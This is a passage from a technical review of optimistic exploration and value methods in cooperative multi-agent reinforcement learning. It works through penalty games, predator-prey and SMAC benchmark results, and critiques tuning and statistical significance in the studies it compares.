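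*Risk Sensitivity in Markov Games and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a systematic review, uses the term "cooperative optimism" for agents that rank actions by the higher quantiles of their returns, in effect assuming that their teammates will choose well. The term fits agents that average out luck before applying the high quantiles, but agents that apply them to raw returns also assume good luck.

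### Optimistic value functions

*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhang and colleagues at MIT and Harvard (not the group that proposed optimistic ε-greedy exploration), puts optimism into the definition of value. For a policy π that gives the probability of each joint action, the value of a state is

V(s) = (1/β) log E[ e^(β Q(s, a)) ], with a drawn from π

This is the entropic risk measure with its sign set to favour high values. The parameter β controls the optimism and is unrelated to the β of hysteretic learning. As β approaches 0, V approaches the ordinary average of Q, and as β grows, V approaches the highest Q among the actions that π ever takes.

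The same quantity has a second form, its dual:

V(s) = max over π̂ of { E[Q(s, a)] under π̂ − (1/β) KL(π̂ ‖ π) }

The agent evaluates an imagined, better policy π̂ instead of the real policy π, with a penalty for how far π̂ departs from π. The KL divergence measures this departure as the sum of π̂(a) log(π̂(a)/π(a)) over all actions. The best π̂ is proportional to π(a) e^(βQ(s, a)), so it shifts probability towards actions with higher Q-values.

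In the penalty game with β = 0.1, an agent that plays a1 with a random teammate assumes that the teammate plays a1 79% of the time instead of 33%. The average payoff under that assumption is 3.74 and the penalty for the assumption is 4.33, so a1 scores −0.59. The same calculation gives −2.65 for a2, and a1 ranks first.

The optimism stops at the agents' actions. The Bellman equation, which links the value of a state to the values of the states that follow, uses a plain average over chance:

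Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

An optimistic V then enters the average for the previous step. An agent that trained on the best quarter of returns valued the ten-step episode of fair coin flips at 10. With this method, every Q in that episode is 0 because the reward of each flip averages 0 whatever the action, so the value of the episode is 0 for any β.

### The two games

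For an agent facing a random teammate, a1 ranks above a2 in the penalty game when

e^(8β) + e^(−12β) > 2

which holds for every β above about 0.041. If the agents know the value of each joint action, the coin counts as 0 and the same threshold applies in the coin version. The table compares this with an agent that puts single sampled payoffs into the exponential, without averaging them first.

| β | a1 | a2 (and a3, if joint values are known) | a3 from single payoffs |
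|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −4.41 | −3.69 | −3.17 |
| 0.05 | −2.94 | −3.26 | −1.85 |
| 0.1 | −0.59 | −2.65 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 4.35 | −1.31 | 6.21 |
| 1 | 6.90 | −0.41 | 10.21 |

With single payoffs, a1 beats a3 only if e^(8β) + ½e^(−12β) > 1 + ½e^(12β), and no positive β satisfies this. When β is small, the comparison depends mostly on the average payoffs, which favour a3, and when β is large, it depends mostly on the payoff from a3's lucky flip.

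The threshold of 0.041 depends on the teammate's behavior and on the scale of the payoffs, since doubling the payoffs halves the threshold. If the teammate ranks a2 first, β must exceed about 0.19 when the teammate explores with ε = 0.5, and about 0.51 when ε = 0.05. An agent that knows the joint values can use a β above all of these thresholds, since β has no upper limit in that case.

### What the sample-based algorithm assumes

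Computing these values exactly requires a model of the game and the policies of all the agents. Zhang and colleagues therefore also derive an algorithm for agents that see only the state, their own actions and the reward. Each agent keeps an exponentiated value Q̄ᵢ for each of its actions and an estimate Z of e^(βV) for each state, and after every step it updates

Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← (1 − α) Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) + (α/β) e^(βr) Z(s′)^γ

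and then moves Z(s) towards the new Q̄ᵢ. (The printed equations drop a factor of β between Z and Q̄ᵢ. In a task that never ends, this multiplies all the values by the same constant and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged.)

The derivation holds only for deterministic transitions, where the joint action fixes the reward and the next state. Every sample then gives the true value of that joint action, so averaging the exponentials averages only over teammates' actions. If transitions or rewards are random, the update also averages exponentials over chance. The agent then computes the last column of the table instead of keeping the Bellman equation's plain average over next states. The algorithm therefore loses the theory's separation between teammates' actions and chance in stochastic environments, where it would matter. This is hard to avoid, because an agent that sees only its own actions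 and rewards faces the slot-machine problem.

### The gridworld and the ball

Zhang and colleagues tested the exact version on a small grid. Each agent occupies one of four positions in a ring and moves by −1, 0 or 1. The team does best when both agents are at position 2, but loses 10 if one of them strays to a neighbouring position. Both staying at position 4 is a safer equilibrium with a lower reward. Agents using the ordinary update mostly ended up at position 4, while those using the optimistic update mostly ended up at position 2. Moves in this grid always succeed, so the experiment shows that the method overcomes relative overgeneralisation but does not test how it handles luck.

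They tested the sample-based algorithm on a task in which two agents tilt a table to keep a ball in the centre. The results table gives the final return over 10 random seeds.

| Method | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, β = 0.04 | 169.2 | 1.6 |
| Optimistic, β = 0.01 | 168.6 | 2.0 |
| Optimistic, β = 0.003 | 168.1 | 2.5 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 167.9 | 2.0 |
| Independent Q-learning | 167.1 | 4.1 |

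Zhang and colleagues conclude that the optimistic versions consistently do better, but the gaps are small. The best optimistic setting beats hysteretic Q-learning by 0.8% and plain Q-learning by 1.3%. With ten seeds and this much spread, equally good methods would show gaps at least this large more than one time in ten, even before correcting for choosing the best of three settings. The weakest optimistic setting beats hysteretic Q-learning by only 0.2 points. Plain Q-learning comes within about 1% of the rest, so the task leaves little room for any method to stand out. The lower variance at β = 0.04 is suggestive, but ten seeds are few for comparing variances.

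### When the teammate does not adapt

Optimism about a teammate helps only if the teammate eventually does its part. Optimistic value functions limit the harm when it doesn't, because the imagined policy π̂ cannot give weight to an action that the real policy never takes. Once all policies are deterministic, π̂ equals π and V is the ordinary value. Zhang and colleagues prove that a deterministic joint policy is then a point where learning can stop if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium. In the penalty game, all five equilibria are such points, including (a2, a2). The optimism therefore has to take effect while the agents are still exploring, and the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

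A teammate may also keep exploring after the team has found the best joint action. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) argues that optimistic methods are good at discovering cooperation but lose it under lasting partner noise. It studies the Stag Hunt, in which each agent chooses to hunt a stag or a hare. With payoffs of 4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare whatever the partner does, and 0 for hunting a stag alone, an agent that compares averages hunts the stag only if its partner does so at least 75% of the time.

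Caution about returns makes this worse. If the agent subtracts 0.2 standard deviations from the stag's average, the threshold rises to about 83%. Adding 0.2 standard deviations lowers it to about 66%. Ganguly and colleagues prove the first effect in general, for an approximation that treats returns as normally distributed, and propose to leave the returns alone and make the learning steps cautious instead. Their method, RATTL, multiplies each step by

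1 / (1 + β p̂(1 − p̂))

where p̂ is a running estimate of how often the partner cooperates. With β = 4, the agent halves its steps when p̂ is 0.5 and takes nearly full steps when the partner is predictable, including one that reliably refuses to cooperate.

RATTL slows learning from good and bad outcomes alike, whereas TDL slows learning only from bad ones. RATTL attributes noise to the partner by watching the partner's actions, so a run of bad luck in the rewards does not change the factor. Ganguly and colleagues report that RATTL kept cooperation near 100% under severe partner noise, where cooperation between ordinary learners collapsed, but that it failed when the partner's behaviour changed extremely fast. RATTL needs the partner's actions, which agents in a Dec-POMDP often cannot observe, although a central learner can supply them during training.

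## How the methods compare on predator-prey and SMAC

Payoff tables are small enough to calculate which joint action each method will select. On larger tasks the methods have to be run, and researchers have mostly used two, predator-prey and SMAC. In predator-prey, agents on a grid must catch moving prey in pairs, and the team loses points when one agent tries alone. In SMAC, agents fight small battles against the computer. Predator-prey works like the penalty game, and optimism fairly clearly helps there. The gains on SMAC are smaller, and ordinary tuning of QMIX has produced larger ones.

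### The rules of predator-prey

Oh and colleagues tested ROE on a version of predator-prey in which eight agents, the predators, hunt eight prey on a grid of 10×10 or 15×15 cells. The prey start in arbitrary places and move at random. Two predators that capture the same prey at the same moment earn the team 10, and a predator that tries alone gets a penalty of 2. A successful pair then leaves the game, so the team can make at most four captures, for a return of 40. Each predator sees only two cells in every direction, and a move up fails with probability 0.1. A harder version adds decoy hares that give a reward of only 1.

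Zhang and colleagues use the same sight range and the same reward of 10, with a penalty of either 2 or 4 for a lone attempt. Two predators next to the same prey are in effect playing the penalty game with a top payoff of 10 and a penalty c. An agent that compares averages therefore does better by attacking only if the other predator attacks with probability above c / (10 + 2c), which is 1/7 for a penalty of 2 and 2/9 for a penalty of 4, compared with 3/8 in the penalty game itself.

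A predator that picks uniformly at random among four moves, standing still and attacking will attack 1/6 of the time. This is just above the threshold of 1/7 for a penalty of 2 but below the threshold of 2/9 for a penalty of 4. Agents that judge actions by their average outcome therefore have a small chance of learning to hunt with a penalty of 2, and should have almost none with a penalty of 4. The estimate is rough because it ignores what happens after the current step.

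The chance at the lower penalty is also brief, because Zhang and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.05 over the first 200,000 steps. Until a predator ranks attacking as its best action, it attacks with probability ε/6, which drops below 1/7 after about 30,000 steps.

### Which methods learn to hunt

Plain QMIX ended at a return of 0 with both penalties, which means its predators stopped attacking. VDN learned to hunt with the penalty of 2 but failed with the penalty of 4, as the estimate would suggest. The estimate does not explain why QMIX failed at 2. Zhang and colleagues attribute VDN's success there to its simpler structure. When they replaced the uniform random moves of ε-greedy with optimistic ones, both methods learned to hunt at both penalties. QTRAN and both variants of Weighted QMIX could also overcome the penalties, but they needed much longer.

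Zhang and colleagues then kept QMIX, set the penalty to 4 and changed only the exploration strategy. Ordinary ε-greedy, noise added to the value estimates, and a curiosity reward all ended at a return of 0. Only the optimistic strategy achieved a higher return.

The noise strategy adds a random number to each action's value and picks the action with the highest total. Each random number is drawn from between −1 and 1, then multiplied by ε and by the gap between the agent's highest and lowest values. The noise can raise the lowest value and lower the highest by at most ε times that gap each, so the lowest-valued action can overtake the highest only if 2ε is greater than 1. Once ε falls below 0.5, after about 105,000 steps, a predator that ranks attacking last no longer attacks.

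The curiosity strategy gives the team a bonus of 0.1 times the difference between two estimates of a joint action's value, one from QMIX and one from an unconstrained network. In the penalty game, QMIX estimated (a1, a1) at −7.76 when its true value is 8, so the bonus would be about 1.6 for that action and about 0.4 for each mismatch. With a random teammate, a1 would then average −4.53 and a2 −3.86, so a1 would still look worse unless the bonuses were more than about twice as large.

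Tao and colleagues varied the penalty more widely, with eight agents and penalties of 0, 2 and 5. With no penalty, every method did well. As the penalty grew, the existing methods stopped trying to capture prey and their returns fell to about 0. Weighted QMIX performed adequately at a moderate penalty but not at a larger one. Their own method, MRVF, did best even at 5. It searches for a good joint action, then searches among better ones, and repeats this until it finds no improvement. It is not an optimistic method in the sense used so far.

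### ROE against fixed risk levels

Oh and colleagues start from the one-step game in which ε-greedy agents settled for 5 instead of 8. For an agent on its own, they report that the three actions have true values of −56, −30 and −26, so each agent prefers a3 even though the team does best when all play a1. DMIX did better without random moves than with ε-greedy, so the random moves made coordination harder. The optimistic agents used a fixed window in this game, so it doesn't test ROE's schedule.

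In predator-prey, over six runs, ε-greedy exploration earned little, and DLTV's bonus occasionally reached the highest return but mostly failed. ROE clearly beat both. To test ROE's schedule, Oh and colleagues then compared ROE, over three runs, with agents that kept one risk level throughout.

- On the grids without hares, risk-neutral predators learned to avoid the penalty but not to hunt. Risk-seeking ones did slightly better in some cases and worse in others.
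- With hares, risk-neutral predators caught only hares. Risk-seeking ones did about as well as ROE on the 15×15 grid but poorly on the 10×10 grid, where it is easier to run into a hare.
- ROE's predators lost points at first, then learned to catch prey on all the grids.

Oh and colleagues give these results only as learning curves, with no final scores. They chose the length of ROE's schedule by a search.

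### SMAC: rewards, maps and difficulty labels

In SMAC each agent controls one unit, and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy at difficulty level 7 out of 10. The team earns a reward of 200 for winning, 10 for each enemy it kills, and 1 for each point of damage it deals. Researchers usually report the share of test battles won.

Most map names list the units on each side, with a letter for the type of unit (m for marines, s for stalkers, z for zealots, h for hydralisks). The maps that matter most here are these:

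| Map | Agents | Enemies | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 2 stalkers, 3 zealots | the same | Easy |
| 3s5z | 3 stalkers, 5 zealots | the same | Easy |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 marines | 6 marines | Hard |
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 stalkers | 5 zealots | Hard |
| MMM2 | 1 medivac, 2 marauders, 7 marines | 1 medivac, 3 marauders, 8 marines | Super hard |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 stalkers, 5 zealots | 3 stalkers, 6 zealots | Super hard |
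| 6h_vs_8z | 6 hydralisks | 8 zealots | Super hard |
| corridor | 6 zealots | 24 zerglings | Super hard |

Papers sometimes give the same SMAC map different difficulty labels, so an average over "the hard maps" can cover different maps in different papers. *QSIM* (2026) calls 3s5z hard. Zhang and colleagues call 10m_vs_11m hard, but Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021) call it easy in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

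The reward for damage matters a great deal because it gives agents feedback long before they win a battle. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025), the policy-gradient method IPPO, trained with only sparse rewards, did not win once on 3m (three marines on each side), 2s3z or 6h_vs_8z.

But the same reward can also mislead agents, which tend to undervalue moving because it earns nothing immediately. Zhang and colleagues studied an agent controlling a Colossus, a large unit with a strong area attack, on the easy map 1c3s5z. Enemies concentrate their fire on the Colossus, so it should move between attacks. After 500,000 training steps, the agent's ordinary network still gave moving far too low a value, but its optimistic network gave it a high one, so the agent tried moving more often when it explored.

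Oh and colleagues saw something similar on MMM2. Agents with a fixed risk level concentrated on attacking early in training and looked for other tactics later, while ROE agents began with other actions and started dealing damage later. Both observations suggest that, on SMAC, optimism helps agents find tactics whose reward comes late. Relative overgeneralisation may explain little of this benefit, since SMAC does not penalise an agent for attacking alone.

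### ROE's win rates on SMAC

Oh and colleagues ran two comparisons on SMAC. The first, on the super-hard maps, compared ROE, ε-greedy exploration and DLTV, each added to DRIMA, with one another and with MAVEN, which has its own architecture. ROE did best over three runs, particularly when the agents acted fully at random before the schedule began. The methods were tuned unevenly. Oh and colleagues tried several schedule lengths for ROE and ε-greedy and kept the best of each, but they ran DLTV and MAVEN with the settings that had worked best in those methods' own papers. DLTV's settings came from single-agent tasks.

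The second comparison has exact numbers. It puts ROE against agents with a fixed risk level, for both DMIX and DRIMA, on eight maps. ROE-N ends risk-neutral, so its counterpart is the risk-neutral agent, and ROE-A's is the risk-averse one. These are the average win rates after 8 million steps, in percent, with the spread over runs. First, ROE-N and its counterpart:

| Map | DMIX, risk-neutral | DMIX, ROE-N | DRIMA, risk-neutral | DRIMA, ROE-N |
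|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 0.6 ± 1.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 3.7 ± 3.3 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 23.5 ± 17.1 | 34.0 ± 14.8 | 6.6 ± 5.8 | 21.1 ± 11.2 |
| corridor | 53.3 ± 29.7 | 66.2 ± 22.6 | 54.0 ± 29.1 | 85.9 ± 5.1 |
| MMM2 | 4.4 ± 8.3 | 51.8 ± 21.8 | 20.7 ± 14.7 | 30.3 ± 23.4 |
| 2s3z | 94.8 ± 4.6 | 94.8 ± 3.8 | 93.3 ± 4.7 | 94.0 ± 3.0 |
| 3s5z | 82.2 ± 14.8 | 84.9 ± 14.6 | 80.3 ± 10.9 | 86.6 ± 6.8 |
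| 5m_vs_6m | 60.7 ± 13.6 | 71.8 ± 7.5 | 77.4 ± 6.0 | 78.1 ± 5.9 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 42.2 ± 26.9 | 60.4 ± 16.2 | 87.0 ± 8.2 | 93.3 ± 10.0 |

And ROE-A with its counterpart:

| Map | DMIX, risk-averse | DMIX, ROE-A | DRIMA, risk-averse | DRIMA, ROE-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 1.3 ± 2.0 | 8.6 ± 8.6 | 1.8 ± 2.7 | 0.7 ± 1.3 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 8.4 ± 7.2 | 12.4 ± 14.2 | 32.5 ± 7.8 | 38.5 ± 16.3 |
| corridor | 12.2 ± 24.7 | 32.0 ± 38.9 | 92.2 ± 4.1 | 92.2 ± 5.2 |
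| MMM2 | 0.2 ± 0.9 | 60.7 ± 40.2 | 5.5 ± 10.6 | 54.4 ± 27.5 |
| 2s3z | 93.7 ± 6.0 | 99.1 ± 1.9 | 97.4 ± 2.6 | 92.9 ± 6.1 |
| 3s5z | 97.7 ± 3.9 | 98.2 ± 2.3 | 81.8 ± 8.0 | 91.4 ± 4.7 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 69.6 ± 7.9 | 79.2 ± 6.9 | 71.1 ± 8.3 | 79.6 ± 6.1 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 81.1 ± 11.5 | 87.7 ± 14.4 |

ROE has the higher average in 26 of the 32 pairs, the lower one in three, and ties in three. The mean gain is 11 percentage points. Almost half of the total gain comes from MMM2, where DMIX rises from 4.4% to 51.8% with ROE-N and from 0.2% to 60.7% with ROE-A. Risk-neutral DRIMA improves much less on that map, from 20.7% to 30.3%. No version exceeds 10% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. On the easy map 2s3z, ROE-A lowers risk-averse DRIMA from 97.4% to 92.9%.

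The agents' final risk level often matters more than how they explored. On 3s_vs_5z, risk-neutral DMIX wins 42% of its battles, while risk-averse DMIX never wins, with or without an optimistic start. But risk-averse DMIX does better on the easy map 3s5z, and on corridor risk-averse DRIMA wins 92% of its battles, compared with 54% for the risk-neutral version. The results give no way to predict which final risk level will suit a new map.

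DRIMA's runs are also relevant to optimism about teammates only. Oh and colleagues left DRIMA's risk level for the environment at its risk-averse default and applied ROE only to its risk level for the agents. The average gain was 9 points, compared with 13 for DMIX, which has a single risk level. But this comparison cannot isolate the effect of separating the two risk levels, because the base algorithms start from different scores and no DRIMA run was optimistic about the environment.

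### How much of ROE's gain could be luck or tuning

These averages come from only five runs for DMIX on the super-hard maps and three for the rest. If the spreads are standard deviations, Welch's t-test can check whether two averages differ by more than their scatter would explain. Only two of the 32 pairs differ significantly at the 5% level, both for DMIX on MMM2 (p of about 0.006 for ROE-N and 0.03 for ROE-A). With 32 tests, one or two would pass by chance even if ROE had no effect. The jump from 4.4% to 51.8% is probably real because it is so large. The rise from 20.7% to 30.3% for DRIMA is well within the noise (p of about 0.6), as is the fall on 2s3z.

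Most of the individual gains are not enough to show that ROE helps. Together they favor ROE more consistently than chance alone would explain, but part of that consistency comes from tuning the schedule length. Oh and colleagues tried three lengths for each algorithm and used a different one depending on the map, while agents with a fixed risk level have no such length to tune. If ROE had no effect and the reported scores were the best of the three, it would still win about 22 of the 29 pairs that are not tied, because the best of three equally good averages beats a fourth three times out of four. ROE won 26, and under those assumptions a result at least that good would occur by chance about one time in 22.

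Picking the best of three also inflates the gain. With three runs each and a spread of 9 points, which is typical of ROE's scores outside MMM2, it adds about 4 points. The average gain outside MMM2 is 7 points.

The schedule lengths that Oh and colleagues chose do not follow their own conclusion that a long schedule helps on super-hard maps and hurts on easy ones. For DRIMA on the easy map 3s5z, they used 500,000 steps for ROE-N and 1,000,000 for ROE-A. On the super-hard map 6h_vs_8z, they used only 100,000 for ROE-N. Someone with a new map would have to search for the schedule length again.

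They also ran DMIX on MMM2 with a schedule of 100,000 steps, longer than any in their search for that algorithm, and reported win rates of 75% for ROE-N and 86.6% for ROE-A. These win rates are from the best of five runs, picked for an analysis of behaviour, so they are not comparable with the averages in the table.

### Optimistic ε-greedy on SMAC

Zhang and colleagues tested their strategy on six SMAC maps: 3s5z, 1c3s5z, 5m_vs_6m, 8m_vs_9m, 10m_vs_11m and MMM2. With optimistic exploration, QMIX and VDN won more often than their plain versions on nearly all of the maps, and their results varied less between runs. Optimistic QMIX finished at least level with weighted QMIX and QTRAN on every map and learned faster. On 10m_vs_11m and MMM2 it also beat the three rival exploration strategies. Two of these, ε-greedy and added noise, did moderately well on those maps after failing completely in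 predator-prey. The third, a curiosity reward, made training less stable.

Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment five times and plotted the median, but gave no table of final scores. The band around each curve covers the middle half of the runs, so it leaves out the best and worst of the five. The curves show how the methods rank, but readers cannot test whether a given gap is larger than the noise.

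The main doubt about the SMAC comparison concerns the baseline's exploration schedule. Zhang and colleagues lowered ε over a million steps for every method, following earlier work on weighted QMIX, whereas Rashid and colleagues had used 50,000 for QMIX. Zhang and colleagues note that plain QMIX and VDN perform poorly with such long exploration. In a 2021 paper, Hu and colleagues found that on two super-hard maps, lowering ε over 500,000 steps instead of 100,000 improved QMIX considerably, but at 1,000,000 its training collapsed. Those runs used a different optimiser and different maps, so the collapse may not carry over, but part of the gap on SMAC may come from a schedule that suits the optimistic method and harms the plain one. A fairer test would use the annealing length that works best for each method.

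### What QMIX achieves with ordinary exploration

The strongest challenge to claims of progress on SMAC is Hu and colleagues' 2021 paper. They noticed that papers proposing successors to QMIX had also changed details of the training code, and that the results conflicted, with QPLEX beating QMIX in one paper and losing to it in another. So they kept QMIX and its ε-greedy exploration and tuned those details.

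- Replacing the RMSProp optimiser with Adam raised the win rate on corridor by 100%.
- Computing targets from several future steps instead of one (a method called Q(λ)) sped up learning, provided λ was small.
- A replay buffer of 5,000 episodes gave more stable training than one of 20,000, because old data go out of date faster when teammates are learning too.
- Increasing the size of the network's hidden layers from 64 to 256 added 18% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z.
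- Lengthening the annealing of ε from 100,000 to 500,000 steps added 38% on 6h_vs_8z and 23% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

The last change is to exploration, and its gain is as large as most of ROE's. The table compares the best of ROE's four scores on each map with three versions of QMIX. The first has a batch size of 128 and otherwise standard settings. The second uses one set of tuned settings for all maps, except that ε is annealed for longer on 6h_vs_8z. Hu and colleagues tuned the third separately for each map.

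| Map | Best ROE score | QMIX, standard | QMIX, common settings | QMIX, tuned per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 8.6% | 3% | 75% | 93% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 38.5% | 0% | 84% | 93% |
| corridor | 92.2% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| MMM2 | 60.7% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 79.6% | 84% | 90% | 90% |
| 3s_vs_5z | 93.3% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

The comparison somewhat favors QMIX. Hu and colleagues report the best median that QMIX reached over five runs, which can be high even if two runs fail, while Oh and colleagues report the average after training. QMIX also had 10 million steps, against 8 million for ROE. Hu and colleagues ran a newer version of StarCraft II and warn that their scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones. But the gaps are too wide for the scoring alone to explain: ROE scored 60 to QMIX's 98 on MMM2, and 9 to QMIX's 75 on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. With ordinary exploration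 and a larger batch, QMIX wins almost every time on MMM2, the map where ROE made its largest gains.

ROE could still improve results on top of the tuned settings, because it changes how agents explore, while most of the tuning changes how fast and how stably the network learns. None of these papers tried ROE or optimistic ε-greedy with those settings. Both methods used RMSProp, a learning rate of 0.0005 and batches of 32 episodes, which are close to the older defaults.

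Hu and colleagues tuned QMIX's competitors the same way, searching for settings on one hard and one super-hard map and using them everywhere. Over nine hard and super-hard maps and a predator-prey task, QMIX averaged 94.9%, VDN 91.2% and OW-QMIX, the optimistic variant of weighted QMIX, 90.5%. Most of the difference comes from 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where QMIX won 75%, OW-QMIX 56% and VDN 43%. On most other maps the three were within a few points. With equal tuning, weighting the loss optimistically brought no gain on SMAC.

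The other two methods also did no better than QMIX on Hu and colleagues' predator-prey task, where QMIX scored 40 and each of them scored 39. Hu and colleagues say that two predators must attack together, but they don't mention a penalty for attacking alone. If there is none, that would explain why QMIX scored so well, since Tao and colleagues found that every method succeeds when the penalty is 0.

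Optimism may help little on SMAC. Hu and colleagues argue that its rewards can be divided among the agents by crediting each with the damage it deals and sharing out the rewards for kills and for winning. One agent's gain then does not depend on another's loss, and a monotonic network can represent the values. Tao and colleagues make the related point that a single agent's action at one step has little effect on the outcome of a battle. SMAC is the opposite of the penalty game in both respects, since one wrong action in that game changes the reward from 8 to −12.

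Hu and colleagues also show that a task's designer can sometimes remove the problem. In the version of the penalty game with a top payoff of 12, they reduced the penalty from 12 to 0.5, and plain QMIX found the best joint action. By the formula above, this lowers the threshold from 1/3 to 1/26, which a teammate acting at random far exceeds. The remedy works if the designer is free to choose the penalty, as in predator-prey, but not if the penalty stands for real damage.

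### Benchmark studies of 2025 and 2026

In their 2020 paper on QMIX and SMAC, Rashid and colleagues listed exploration beyond ε-greedy as an open problem and proposed the super-hard maps as a test for it. Those maps are now a weak test, because tuned QMIX can win on all of them with ε-greedy exploration. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023) again report that a better-implemented QMIX reaches the state of the art on SMAC in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, a later version of the tuned-QMIX work.

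Some recent papers use the stronger baseline. *MA-JEPA* (2026) compares its method, which learns a model of the environment, with the tuned QMIX code that Hu and colleagues released. This baseline uses Adam, batches of 128 episodes and λ = 0.6, with ε falling from 1.0 to 0.05 over 100,000 steps.

Tao and colleagues ran MRVF and six other methods on SMAC and counted the maps on which each was among the best or worst, treating scores within 5 points as equal. MRVF was among the best on six maps, a monotonic method called NA²Q on four, QMIX and ResQ on three each, and QPLEX, QTRAN and weighted QMIX on one each. QTRAN was among the worst on five. Weighted QMIX did well on bane_vs_bane but poorly on 5m_vs_6m and 3s_vs_5z. Plain QMIX therefore came out ahead of weighted QMIX in this 2026 comparison, as it had in 2021 when Hu and colleagues tuned the methods equally. However, Tao and colleagues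 used the central variant, CW-QMIX, and Hu and colleagues used the optimistic one.

Papers also use different maps, which makes their results confusing to compare. *Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage* (2025) reports that the QMIX and OW-QMIX papers each used six SMAC maps, and that four other papers used between four and eleven. It uses nearly 20 itself, but they are maps from SMACv2, a randomised successor to SMAC, under the old names. Its MMM2 scores are therefore for a different task from the MMM2 scores in the tables above.

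Statistical practice has improved in some papers. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) runs a t-test between the best method and each of the others on every map, and marks the methods that are not significantly different from the best. Zhao and colleagues did the same for COE. On 3s_vs_5z, COE averaged 45% and MAVEN 29%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

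Newer exploration papers have partly moved from SMAC to SMAX, a faster imitation that does not need StarCraft II. Oh, Yoon and Kim ran each SMAX setting ten times, twice the usual number. Son and colleagues describe EFXplorer as competitive with or better than VDN, independent Q-learning and QMIX on SMAX. On tasks in which agents jointly control a walking robot, it matched or slightly outperformed the baselines.

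### No common table

The four most informative studies of optimism and its baselines on SMAC differ in almost every choice that could affect a score.

| Study | Base algorithm | SMAC maps | Runs | How exploration was set | Score reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues (ROE) | DMIX, DRIMA | 8 | 3 to 5 | Schedule length chosen per map | Average win rate after training |
| Zhang and colleagues (optimistic ε-greedy) | QMIX, VDN | 6 | 5 | ε lowered over 1,000,000 steps | Curves of the median |
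| Zhao and colleagues (COE) | QMIX | 2 | 5 | Bonus weights tuned on one map | Average over all of training |
| Hu and colleagues (tuned QMIX) | QMIX and successors | 15 | 5 | ε lowered over 100,000 steps on most maps | Best median win rate |

None of the papers compares any two of ROE, optimistic ε-greedy and COE directly. ROE and optimistic ε-greedy were both tested on three SMAC maps (3s5z, 5m_vs_6m and MMM2), ROE and COE share one map, and optimistic ε-greedy and COE share none. Scores for the same method on the same map can also differ widely between papers. Plain QMIX wins 13% of its battles on 3s_vs_5z in Zhao and colleagues' table and 96% in Hu and colleagues'. The first figure is an average over four million training steps, including the early battles that the agents nearly always lost, while the second is the best median win rate in up to ten million steps. This 83-point gap is larger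 than almost any gain that an optimistic method has shown on SMAC.

Differences in set-up matter less in predator-prey, because teams mostly either give up attacking and earn 0 or learn to hunt and earn far more. A few runs are enough to tell these outcomes apart. Oh et al. and Zhang et al. used different base algorithms, but both found that ε-greedy exploration fails in predator-prey and that their own optimistic method succeeds.

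## How much chance and hidden information the benchmarks contain

An optimistic team goes wrong when it mistakes a lucky result for a sign of a good action, as in the coin version of the penalty game. A benchmark can expose this weakness only if it contains enough chance. Most SMAC maps seem to contain little. SMACv2, its successor, contains more, but the papers on ROE, optimistic ε-greedy and COE report no scores on it.

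### Winning by the clock

Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested in *SMACv2* how much agents in SMAC need to react to events. If every battle starts in the same state and each joint action always has the same effect in a given state, a team with a fixed plan passes through the same states every time, so its observations add no information beyond the time step. At least one of the best joint policies is therefore a fixed sequence of actions for each agent. Researchers call such a policy open-loop, and one that responds to observations closed-loop.

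Ellis and colleagues trained open-loop and closed-loop policies with QMIX and with MAPPO, whose critic sees the true state during training. The open-loop agents saw only the time step and their own ID. Open-loop MAPPO did as well as closed-loop MAPPO on 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane. On 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m it fell well behind but still won many battles. Open-loop QMIX did well on MMM2 and on 2c_vs_64zg, where open-loop MAPPO learned nothing. Neither method found a good open-loop policy on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z or 5m_vs_6m.

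The open-loop agents still received some information about the enemies. SMAC gives each agent a list of the actions it can currently take, which includes attacking an enemy only if that enemy is within range. At least the MAPPO agents kept this list, so they could tell which enemies were within range. Without it they might have won less often.

### Predicting values from the clock

In a second experiment, Ellis and colleagues recorded thousands of battles by trained QMIX teams and trained a new network to reproduce the teams' estimates of Q_tot. They then hid some or all of the unit information but left the time step visible. The table gives the network's root-mean-square error as a share of the average Q_tot. The first four maps are the ones that open-loop agents could not learn.

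| Map | Error with nothing hidden | Error with the time step only |
|---|---|---|
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 4.1% | 8.7% |
| corridor | 3.7% | 7.8% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 5.2% | 12% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 14% | 21% |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| 8m_vs_9m | 3.6% | 6.1% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| 3s_vs_5z | 2.5% | 3.7% |

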